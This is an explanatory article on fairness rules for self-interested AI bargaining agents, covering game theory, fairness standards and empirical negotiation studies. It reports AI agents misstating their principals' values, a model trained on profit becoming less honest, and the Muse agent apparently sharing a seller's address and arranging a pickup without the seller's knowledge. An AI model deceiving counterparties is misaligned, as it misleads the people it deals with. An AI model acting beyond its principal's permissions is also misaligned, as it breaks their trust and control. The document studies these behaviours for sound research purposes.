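# Fairness among self-interested AI agents: how strategic agents respond to fairness constraints

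## Self-interested AI agents and fairness constraints

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. The agents discussed here usually run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples, and they act for a person or firm, for example by haggling over a price, booking a room or applying for a loan. A fairness constraint is any rule, instruction, reward or limit meant to make outcomes or treatment fair. Constraining agents with opposed interests is difficult because the constraint changes which actions are in each agent's interest. A rule that would give fair results if every agent carried on as before may give unfair results because the agents change their behaviour in response.

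Economists have long studied this problem in people and firms. Game theory studies what parties do when each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested choices still lead to it. Both apply fairly directly to software agents, although language models often behave differently than the theory predicts.

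### What an agent is and whom it acts for

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as autonomous software that perceives, reasons and acts in digital environments to achieve goals for human principals. A principal is the person or firm an agent acts for. Anthropic uses the word in much the same way in its guidance for its Claude models. Under this guidance, Claude should follow and act for its principals, and weigh the interests of third parties without acting for them.

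Someone writes instructions for the model, such as "sell this bicycle for as much as you can". The model uses these instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far to produce a next step, such as a message, an offer or a payment. Surrounding software carries out the step and adds the result to the record, and the process repeats until the task ends.

The agent doesn't need to want anything for that loop to work. Given those instructions, the model will tend to produce high asking prices and reasons for them, because they fit the instructions. Training can have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a training program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is the seller's profit, the model drifts towards whatever raises that profit. A self-interested agent therefore pursues its principal's payoff and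 gives other people's payoffs no weight unless someone has told or trained it to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) similarly ask readers to take words like "lying" and "deceiving" as metaphors when they describe a language model.

In one set of experiments, researchers used reinforcement learning to raise the earnings of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in simulated bargaining. The model became a stronger bargainer but a less honest one. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) cites two earlier results in which specialised reinforcement learning improved agents in one-on-one trade, and develops a version of this training for markets with several buyers.

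Instructions seem to have a weaker effect, at least in the one large test with real people's goods. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each had a Claude agent swap books for them. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) reports that 201 people took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Some of the cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their own person's list so that every agent could bring one home, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The instructions therefore changed what the agents aimed at, but the ruthless agents came out ahead by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

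Not every agent is self-interested by default. In its guidance, Anthropic gives third parties some weight from the start, and because a training score never fully captures what its designer intended, nobody can be certain what a trained agent will pursue. Self-interest is still the sensible assumption for someone designing a rule, because a rule that works among self-interested agents will usually work among considerate ones too, and it is much less safe to assume the reverse.

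### Where agents already trade

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates on its user's behalf (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*). It reached the top of the App Store that month, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, describes an early user who let Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup, but the seller did not know that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones that the seller had already granted.

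Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some online retailers accept agents that shop for consumers, while others, including Amazon, block them.

Trade between AI agents, with no person taking part in the conversation, has mostly happened in experiments so far. *Project Swap* is the most recent large one. It followed Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which had already shown that agents can sell real belongings for real money. Anthropic's researchers expect such trade to move beyond experiments soon. They write in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents' dealings with each other could plausibly outnumber all dealings that involve people, and that this could happen before anyone understands what makes dealings among agents go well.

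### A bicycle and an equal-split rule

Suppose a buyer values a second-hand bicycle at 80, the seller would accept 40 or more, and each sends an agent to negotiate. The surplus is the gain a trade creates, which is the buyer's value minus the seller's minimum price, or 80 − 40 = 40. Each side's outside option is what it gets without a deal. Here both sides would gain zero, because the buyer would keep the money and the seller would keep the bicycle.

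At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 80 − *p*. The price determines how they split the total gain of 40, but doesn't change that total as long as the trade goes through. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) uses the same payoffs for its buyer and seller, and notes how much room they leave for bluffing.

Now the marketplace operator introduces an equal-split rule, which sets the price so that both sides gain the same surplus. Each agent reports its principal's limit, and if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports. With truthful reports, the price is (40 + 80) / 2 = 60, and each side gains 20.

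But the operator sees only the limits that the agents report, which may not be the true ones. If the seller's agent claims a minimum of 60, the midpoint moves to 70, and the seller gains 30 while the buyer gains 10. The buyer's agent can also misreport. If it claims that the bicycle is worth only 55 to its principal while the seller's agent still claims 60, no price satisfies both reported limits, so no trade happens and 40 of surplus is lost.

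| Seller's claim | Buyer's claim | Price | Seller's true gain | Buyer's true gain | Gain to each side, going by the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 55 | no trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the most worrying because an auditor who works from the claims finds an equal split in every row, even where the seller has taken three quarters of the surplus. To the auditor, the two parties in the bottom row appear to have had nothing to gain from each other. The rule always passes its own test because the test uses numbers that the agents chose.

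So we have to judge a fairness rule by the outcome after agents have adjusted to it, measured by their principals' true values. We need three more terms to predict that outcome.

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given the rules and what the others do. If the seller's agent knows that the buyer's agent will claim 80, its best response is to claim 80 too, which raises the price to 80 and gives the seller the whole surplus. An equilibrium is a state in which every agent is playing a best response to the others. When both agents know both true values, any pair of matching claims between 40 and 80 is an equilibrium, so the equal-split rule no longer determines how the surplus is split. If both claim 60, the price is fair even though both reports are false. If both claim 75, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. A standoff, in which the seller's agent claims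 80 and the buyer's agent claims 40, is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its claim alone.

A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting what it wants. The equal-split rule is not strategyproof. A fixed price of 60 that each side accepts or rejects is, because no answer can change the price and a false answer can only lose a good trade or cause a bad one. But a fixed price can block worthwhile trades of other bicycles. If the seller's true minimum were 65, it would block a trade worth 15. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when values are private and nobody knows beforehand whether a trade is worthwhile, no mechanism can secure every worthwhile trade while also giving both sides no reason to lie, leaving nobody worse off than with no deal, and running without a subsidy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with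 Private Information* (2026) uses this result as its theoretical backdrop.

Language-model agents do shade their claims like this, though less skilfully than the theory assumes. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used almost exactly the bicycle rule. A buyer and a seller each name a price along with a message, and they trade at the midpoint if their bids cross within six rounds. A separate model then graded honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the agent's own interest). When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents from all five models tested averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the grade for "misleading but technically true". *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain bargaining and found that buyers with a high private value posed as low-value buyers at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation, while low-value buyers posed as high-value ones at a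 rate of 1.3%. Buyers did not pose more often when it would have earned them more, however, so the posing looks more like a habit picked up from human bargaining than a calculated best response.

The lost trade in the bottom row is possible but rare with today's untrained models. Between 97.5% and 100% of the negotiations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran with off-the-shelf models ended in a deal. A deal that benefited both sides was always available, and six rounds gave the agents time to back down from extreme claims, which the one-shot bicycle rule does not. However, when the researchers trained buyer and seller together on profit, total welfare fell below that of the untrained pair. Welfare in this set-up is lost only when a deal fails, so the trained agents must have walked away from trades that would have benefited both sides.

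The agent may not know its principal's true value either, so a wrong report can be an honest mistake. In Anthropic's *Project Swap*, each person ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat the agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. *Project Swap* attributes most of the market's shortfall to this missing information rather than to how the agents traded.

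### Four places for a constraint

The equal-split rule, one way to make the bicycle market fairer, belongs to the most familiar family of fairness constraints, rules for dividing goods. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a case with no seller's cost to dispute, in which two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. They suggest letting the agents bid, so that the one that gives up the booking receives compensation it can spend on something its user cares about more. An agent can still gain by overstating how much its user minds losing the booking.

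A constraint can also apply to the rule that selects among applicants. Suppose the bicycle shop offers credit and many buyers' agents apply for it. The shop might have to satisfy group parity, which means accepting applicants from different groups at equal rates. The applicants' agents will then look at what gets an application accepted under the new rule and change what they submit.

As a third option, a regulator could cap how much the price of the same bicycle may differ between customers. Sellers' agents would take the cap into account when resetting their prices, and they could comply by raising the low price instead of lowering the high one.

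The remaining place for a fairness constraint is inside the agent, in its instructions or training. According to Colliander, who draws on the *Financial Times*, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome, and has looked at having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The bicycle example shows the risk of constraining only one agent. If the seller's agent must report its true minimum of 40 and the buyer's agent is left free, the buyer's best response is to claim 40 too. The price drops to 40, and the seller gains nothing from the sale. A marketplace can impose a division rule, a selection rule or a price cap on everyone who enters, but an agent's instructions usually come from whoever sends it, and that person has little reason to send an honest agent unless the other side must do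 the same.

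## Choosing a fairness standard and measuring it

Under the equal-split rule for the bicycle, a price is fair when both sides gain the same amount. Other standards are just as easy to defend, and they often lead to a different split. Each standard depends on different information, so the choice of standard changes what an agent has reason to lie about.

### Three ways to divide 100 dollars

Suppose two agents must divide 100 dollars between their principals, A and B. Each dollar adds 1 to A's payoff but only 0.5 to B's, perhaps because B is richer and has less use for it. If the agents fail to agree, neither principal gets anything. Call the two payoffs *a* and *b*.

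The largest-total standard picks the split with the highest *a* + *b*. A dollar always adds more to the total when A has it, so A gets all 100. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in small strategic games, credits this standard to the economist John Harsanyi and uses it for its main scores. The standard ignores how the total is divided, so payoffs of 2 and 6 score the same as 4 and 4. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which repeats an earlier test of negotiating language models, notes that the original measure, a sum, did not consider fairness.

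The equal-payoff standard, or max-min, picks the split that makes the smaller payoff as large as possible. People usually credit it to the philosopher John Rawls. With money, you can keep moving dollars to whoever is behind until the payoffs match. If A gets *x* of 100 dollars and B gets half as much payoff per dollar as A, the payoffs match when *x* = 0.5(100 − *x*), so A gets 33.3 dollars, B gets 66.7, and each has a payoff of 33.3. If a dollar means less to B because B is rich, this standard awkwardly gives the richer person more of the money.

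The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. This product is (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀), where *a* and *b* are the payoffs and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the outside options. Both outside options are zero here, so the product is *x* × 0.5(100 − *x*), which is highest when A and B get 50 dollars each. The 0.5 halves the product for every split, so it doesn't change which split is chosen. This reflects the idea, explained in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023), that the size of the unit in which we measure someone's payoff has no intrinsic meaning, so changing the unit shouldn't change the deal.

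This is also a practical advantage, because the other two standards require someone to establish that a dollar is worth half as much to B as to A, which nobody can observe directly. The bicycle example avoided this problem because it counted both sides' gains in dollars. In that example, the Nash solution and the equal-split rule both give a price of 60, while maximizing the total doesn't single out a price, because every price from 40 to 80 creates the same surplus.

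### How the standard decides which lie pays

The table shows what happens to the split, in dollars, when one agent lies to the operator and the other tells the truth.

| Standard | What it maximises | Honest split (A / B) | B claims a dollar is worth 0.25 | A claims an outside option of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | *a* + *b* | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Equal payoffs | min(*a*, *b*) | 33.3 / 66.7 | 20 / 80 | 33.3 / 66.7 |
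| Nash | (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀) | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

Under the equal-payoff standard, an agent gains by understating how much money is worth to it. B's lie brings in 80 dollars and raises B's true payoff from 33.3 to 40, while A's falls to 20. As in the bicycle market, the reported payoffs are still equal, at 20 each. A's agent could respond by claiming that a dollar is worth only 0.25 to A too, which brings the split back to 50/50. But each agent then has a reason to claim an even lower value, and the claims can keep falling without limit because the split depends only on the ratio between them.

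Under the largest-total standard, B's agent profits by overstating, rather than understating, what a dollar is worth to B. If it claims that a dollar is worth 2 to B, B gets all 100 dollars, and the true total falls from 100 to 50.

Neither of those lies changes the Nash split, but lying about an outside option does, as the seller did with the false minimum price in the bicycle example. If A's agent falsely claims that A would get 20 dollars without a deal, the product becomes (*x* − 20) × 0.5(100 − *x*), which is highest halfway between 20 and 100, at 60. A therefore gains 50 cents for each dollar of overstatement. B's agent can cancel this gain by claiming 20 dollars too. But if the two claims add up to more than 100 dollars, no split satisfies both and the money is not divided.

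An agent can also report its outside option truthfully and still have chosen it strategically. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes a game that Nash analysed in 1953, in which each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the Nash solution then sets the deal based on those choices. An agent in this game would look for a threat that hurts the other side more than it hurts the agent itself.

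Fixing the outside option in advance removes this problem but doesn't make the Nash solution strategyproof. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that it isn't strategyproof when items are shared out by lottery, even if each agent either wants an item or doesn't. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) shows that parties can manipulate both the equal-payoff and the Nash methods. In the 100-dollar example, suppose each extra dollar is worth less to B than the one before, so that B's payoff is the square root of the dollars received. The Nash solution gives B 33.3 dollars if B's agent reports this truthfully, but 50 if the agent claims that every dollar is worth the same to B.

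With several goods to divide, agents can lie about which ones they want most. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) compares an equal-payoff rule with a rule that maximises the Nash product. The equal-payoff rule first rescales everyone's values so that the whole pile is worth 1 to each person. In the 100-dollar example, this would give a 50/50 split and make B's lie useless. With several goods, however, agents can easily work out a small, profitable lie, which is to understate the value of the goods they are getting and overstate the value of the others. In one of the paper's examples, a person who values a good at 3 gets 55/59 of it by telling the truth and all of it by saying 2.5.

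Under the Nash rule, slightly exaggerating the value of a good that you aren't getting changes nothing. Lying about a good that you are getting can benefit you, but whether to overstate or understate its value depends on everyone else's values. This gives some protection against agents that have little information about their rivals, though probably less against agents that can run thousands of simulated divisions before they report.

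The Nash rule can also disadvantage people with flexible tastes. Suppose three people each want a different good and a fourth likes all three equally. The Nash rule gives the fourth person a quarter of each good and gives each of the others three quarters of the only good they want. The equal-payoff rule splits each good evenly between the two people who want it. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think the even split gives the flexible person too much, but others could reasonably disagree.

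### Envy, and goods that nobody can cut in half

A division is envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own. If *S*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share and *v*ᵢ is its valuation, this means *v*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*S*ⱼ) for every other agent *j*. Checking this doesn't require comparing one agent's payoff with another's. Among splits that hand out all 100 dollars, only 50/50 is envy-free, because A and B both prefer more money to less. Under the equal-payoff split, A envies B, who gets 66.7 dollars.

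Indivisible goods make envy harder to avoid. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with three items and two people. The first person values the items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | Largest total, and largest Nash product |
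| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | Max-min |
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Exactly equal payoffs |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Envy-free |

The divisions in the bottom two rows each leave an item unused. Exact equality is a poor choice here because the max-min division makes both people better off. No division that hands out all three items is envy-free, so avoiding envy means leaving something unused.

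The usual way to allow some envy is EF1 (envy-freeness up to one good). It lets *i* envy *j* as long as removing some single item *g* from *j*'s share would end the envy: *v*ᵢ(*S*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ(*S*ⱼ without *g*). The top two rows both satisfy EF1. In the first row, for example, the second person values their own share at 40 and the other share at 60, but would value the other share at 25 without item 1.

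### Parity between groups

A market could satisfy these standards in individual deals and still treat a whole group worse. *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore adapts group parity to systems of interacting agents. It uses protected attributes, characteristics that should not lower an agent's expected reward. In its example, people drive some of a city's cars and AI drives the rest. If being driven by a person is the protected attribute, parity requires that a human-driven car and an otherwise identical AI-driven car have the same expected reward, E[*R*(*x*)] = E[*R*(*y*)], where the reward depends on things like journey time and cost.

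Counterfactual fairness compares the same agent with and without a given attribute, holding everything else constant. Conditional parity compares agents only within the same class, such as cars with a similar top speed, when that class may legitimately do better or worse than others.

Their measure of how far a system falls short of parity adds up signed differences, so differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If human-driven cars do 10 better than AI-driven ones among fast cars and 10 worse among slow cars, the sum is zero, and the system appears to satisfy parity even though neither class does. Adding up absolute differences avoids this.

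*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases a training penalty on absolute differences. The agents gathered berries in a simulation where half of each team could move only every second turn. The penalty cut the disparity between slow and fast agents by up to 50–60%. But in the fairest version, the fast agents earned 56% less than under ordinary training, and the slow agents, whom the penalty was meant to help, earned 53% less.

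The researchers present this as a sacrifice that both groups share. It may be little more than levelling down, since halving everyone's reward would also halve the gap between the groups. Parity figures should therefore be reported with each group's payoff. Parity should also be checked after agents have had time to respond, because some parity rules cause a fairness reversal, where the gap ends up wider than it would be without the rule.

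### How often deals are both efficient and equal

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a set of 160 negotiation tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The agents bargain over a price and over other terms, such as delivery time or the length of a lease. Changing the price only moves surplus from one side to the other, but changing the other terms can increase the total. If a tenant badly wants a long lease and the landlord hardly minds, agreeing to one leaves more surplus for them to share.

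The researchers wrote each agent's true values into its instructions, so they could calculate the largest joint surplus available in each task and express each side's gain as a fraction of it. They counted a deal as efficient if the two fractions added up to at least 0.95. They also counted it as fair if the product of the fractions was at least 0.20, out of a possible 0.25. This test of equality is fairly lenient, since a fully efficient deal passes with a split of up to about 72 to 28.

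Even so, none of the five models met both tests in more than 8.9% of its agreements. The models had little trouble reaching agreement, and at most 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, but the deals captured only 57% to 67% of the available surplus on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached efficient deals most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% were both efficient and fair. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 14.5% and 8.1%, so a larger share of its efficient deals were fair.

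Liu and colleagues conclude that deals can fail on efficiency and fairness independently. Their plots of each side's gain support this, but their fairness test uses the product of the two gains, so it doesn't isolate equality. If each side gets 0.4 of the available surplus, the deal is equal, but the product is 0.16 and the deal fails the test. Their headline score also uses the product, so it doesn't separate inequality from waste either. An efficient deal split 90 to 10 and an equal deal that wastes 40% of the surplus both have a product of 0.09, so they get the same score if the agents take equally long to reach them. Someone trying to repair a market needs to know whether its deals are unequal or wasteful, so it's better to report the total gain and each side's share of it separately.

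The choice of standard matters less for comparing models. The total, the product and the smaller gain rank AgenticPay's five models in the same order, apart from a near-tie for last place. *GT-HarmBench* also found that its three measures largely agreed.

### What people and language models judge fair

A designer might try to choose a fairness standard by asking people or by leaving the judgement to the agents. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 150 people with language models' answers to the same questions. Each question described four pirates sharing ten items and told respondents what the items were worth to them. It then asked whether they found their share acceptable or, in other versions, whether they wanted to swap with another pirate. Keeping the share counted as judging it fair.

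They also tested two standards that depend only on the value of one's own share. A share is proportional if it's worth at least a quarter of the whole treasure to the pirate who gets it. It meets the maximin share standard if it's worth at least as much as the pirate could guarantee by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one. The table gives the percentage of shares that respondents judged fair.

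| Standard the division meets | People | DeepSeek-70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy-free | 81% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Proportional | 66% | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Maximin share | 46% | 42% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| EF1, with some envy | 39% | 34% | 5% | 4% |

People and models both favoured envy-free shares, followed by proportional ones. But most of the models were much stricter than people about the weaker standards, and the advanced reasoning models almost never accepted them.

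Self-interest may explain part of this. A respondent that swaps whenever it gains will keep every envy-free share and give up every EF1 share in which it envies someone, even if fairness plays no part in its choice. The models swapped much like this. Most never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, while people did so in 17% of the cases where they could. But self-interest can't explain all of it, because the models were also stricter than people when asked only whether the share was acceptable.

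In a real negotiation, an agent this strict could turn down a share that its principal would have accepted. It may hold out for an envy-free division of all the items when none exists, as in the three-item example. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question largely determined which standard they used. The models mostly checked for proportionality or envy when asked about acceptability, but mostly considered their own payoff when asked about swapping. It's therefore safer to write the standard into an agent's instructions than to ask it to be fair.

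People's answers don't settle which standard to choose either. They came mostly from the United States and Canada, and the questions left out need and merit. People also seem to apply a different standard when they divide things between others. They then often choose the most equal payoffs, according to Hosseini and Khanna, whereas four language models from 2024 rarely did so unless the division was also envy-free. Two of those models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did prefer equal payoffs when they could pick from a list of options, so part of their difficulty may have been finding an equal division.

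### What to record

Whichever standard a designer chooses, checking it takes more than a list of final prices.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Each principal's true values, and separately what its agent reported | Comparing the two shows whether a false report moved the split |
| Each side's true outside option, and separately what its agent claimed | The Nash solution and the equal-split rule both measure gains from this point |
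| Negotiations that failed, with the surplus that was available | Otherwise a market that drives away its worst-treated users looks fairer than it is |
| Every term of the deal, as well as the price | Terms such as delivery time can create surplus or waste it |
| Protected attributes, with each group's payoffs over time | Small gaps can build up across many decisions |

The last row is based on *MAFE* (2025), which presents a set of simulated environments for studying fairness among several agents. It reports that fixes at single decision points often fail to reduce disparities that accumulate over time.

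True values are the hardest item to get. Experimenters can assign them, as in AgenticPay, but the operator of a live market has to ask for them. The agent's log isn't a reliable substitute, because the agent may have misunderstood its principal, as often happened with the book rankings in Project Swap, or the principal may have deliberately misled it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) shows that a user can sometimes gain by giving their agent false values, because the agent then plays differently against its rivals.

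The best option is probably to ask a sample of principals before the bargaining starts, and to keep their answers from the agents and out of the rule that sets the price. A principal has little reason to misstate an answer that can't affect the deal. Asking principals afterwards whether they were happy with the result is easier but much less informative, because they may not notice that their agent got them a worse deal than another agent would have.

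## Predicting how bargaining agents respond to an equal-split rule

An operator that records true values can check a rule's effects afterwards, but it's better to know beforehand how agents will respond. Game theory offers a way to work this out. It gives clear answers for the equal-split rule, but it assumes that agents maximize their own payoffs, which language models often don't do.

### Five steps to a forecast

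1. List what each agent can do and what it knows that the others don't.
2. Write down its payoff under the rule, using its principal's true value.
3. Find its best response to whatever the others might do.
4. Find the equilibrium, where all the best responses fit together.
5. Score the equilibrium on true values, and compare it with what would happen without the rule.

The last step compares the rule with having no rule because a rule that agents exploit can still be an improvement, and a rule can produce equal gains by preventing trades that would otherwise have happened.

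### The split-the-difference auction

In the bicycle example, both agents knew both limits. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) analysed the same midpoint rule when each side knows only its own limit. The item is worth *v* to the buyer, and the seller's cost *c* is the least the seller would accept. Both *v* and *c* are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither depends on the other. The buyer's agent names a bid *b* while the seller's agent names an ask *s*. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, they trade at (*b* + *s*)/2, so the buyer gains *v* − (*b* + *s*)/2 and the seller gains (*b* + *s*)/2 − *c*. Otherwise both gain zero.

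To find the buyer's best response, suppose that sellers' asks spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask *s*₀, and consider raising the bid by a tiny amount. The buyer pays half of the increase in every trade that it would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is proportional to *b* − *s*₀. In return it wins a few extra trades with sellers whose ask was just above the old bid, and each of these is worth *v* − *b*. The two effects cancel out when

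*v* − *b* = (*b* − *s*₀)/2, which gives *b* = (2*v* + *s*₀)/3.

The seller's problem is symmetric. If the highest bid any buyer makes is *b*₁, the seller's best ask is *s* = (2*c* + *b*₁)/3.

In equilibrium these two formulas have to agree with each other. The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so *s*₀ = *b*₁/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so *b*₁ = (2 + *s*₀)/3. Solving the pair gives *s*₀ = 1/4 and *b*₁ = 3/4, and therefore

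*b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and *s* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if 2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. The agents therefore miss every worthwhile trade with a surplus below 1/4. These are 7/16 of all worthwhile trades, but the least valuable ones. A surplus of size *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the possible gains average ∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* from 0 to 1, which is 1/6 per pair. Integrating from 1/4 instead gives the gains the agents realize, which average 9/64 per pair. That is 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

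The table compares this equilibrium with some alternatives. It gives average gains over all pairs, including those that don't trade.

| How the parties trade | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-split rule, both agents honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
| Equal-split rule, honest seller, buyer best-responds | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Equal-split rule, equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |
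| Fixed price of 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 75% |
| No rule, seller names a take-it-or-leave-it price | 0.042 | 0.083 | 75% |

If the seller would otherwise name the price, the equal-split rule is worth having even though both agents lie under it, because it raises the total gains from trade and removes the seller's two-to-one advantage. Both agents would do better if both were honest, but an agent does worse if it alone is honest. For example, an honest seller facing a buyer that best-responds gets a quarter of the gains.

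In equilibrium, the buyer's and seller's gains are also equal only on average. The price is (*v* + *c* + 0.5)/3, and the buyer's gain exceeds the seller's by (*v* + *c* − 1)/3, so the two are equal only when *v* and *c* add up to 1. If the limits for the bicycle could have been anywhere from 0 to 100, the buyer who values it at 80 would bid 61.7, the seller with a minimum of 40 would ask 51.7, and the price would be 56.7 instead of 60. The buyer would gain 23.3 and the seller 16.7. Someone who regularly sells expensive things would repeatedly gain less than the buyers, even though gains across the whole market were equal on average.

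The auction has other equilibria too, including a standoff like the one over the bicycle, where every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1 and nobody trades. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989) prove in *Bilateral trade with the sealed bid k-double auction* that many equilibria can exist, and that they are inefficient for generic beliefs about the other side's value. Even in the favourable uniform case, a designer can't use the formulas to predict which equilibrium the agents will settle on.

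### What the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Changing the rule cannot recover the missing 16% if each side may refuse to take part and nobody adds money from outside. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) prove in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under these conditions and with these uniform values, no equilibrium of any bargaining game gives higher expected gains.

Their general theorem, mentioned with the bicycle example, is that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade without a subsidy or someone taking part at an expected loss. It applies when the two traders' values are independent and can fall anywhere within their ranges, if those ranges overlap.

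This holds for ten rounds of haggling as well as for a single sealed bid because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a designer could ask both agents for their true limits, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the designer, it could also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which equilibrium rules out. Every equilibrium therefore has an honest-reporting equivalent, so a proof about honest reporting applies to all of them.

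Neither agent can improve its price by lying if the buyer pays *c*, the lowest value it could have reported and still got the item, and the seller receives *v*, the highest cost it could have reported and still sold it. But each trade then requires a subsidy of *v* − *c*. In the uniform case, this subsidy averages 1/6 per pair, equal to the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

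The theorem still allows rules that work fairly well. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible rule keeps at least half of the possible gains, whatever the distributions of value and cost, and that for some distributions it keeps barely more than half. Strategyproof rules are more limited. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that, within a broad class of rules, any strategyproof rule that uses no subsidy and never makes anyone trade at a loss amounts to a fixed price, possibly picked at random. With uniform values, the best fixed price is 0.5, which keeps 75% of the gains. The equal-split rule keeps more than that, even though agents lie under it, provided that they find the right equilibrium.

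Trade can be fully efficient when the theorem's conditions fail. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. A fixed price also works if every buyer is known to value the item above every seller's cost. The theorem also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however much it already has. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay.

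An operator pursuing its own interests can cause larger losses than the theorem makes unavoidable. Myerson and Satterthwaite also analyse how a broker would maximise its profit if the two sides could trade only through it. With uniform values, it would block every trade with a gain below 1/2, losing half of the possible gains. A forecast should therefore treat a marketplace that sets the rules and takes a cut as another self-interested party.

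### Two agents with the same fair rule

In the auction, trades fail because agents misreport. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) describes how trades can also fail when both agents follow an equal-surplus rule exactly.

Suppose a seller has no production costs, so the item's whole value to the buyer is surplus and an equal split means charging half of that value. Nobody knows the value for certain, so the seller's agent estimates it from customer data and the buyer's agent relies on what its principal has told it. If the seller's agent estimates 100 dollars and the buyer's agent estimates 90, the seller's agent asks for 50 and the buyer's agent will pay at most 45. They are 5 dollars apart, so the deal fails and the buyer goes without an item worth perhaps 95 dollars.

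In general, the seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of its estimate *m*ˢ, and the buyer's agent demands a share *σ* of its own estimate *m*ᴮ. They trade only if (1 − *η*)*m*ˢ ≤ (1 − *σ*)*m*ᴮ. When the two shares are equal, this becomes *m*ˢ ≤ *m*ᴮ, so the sale fails whenever the seller's agent has the higher estimate. If each agent is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all sales fail, even if the estimates differ only slightly.

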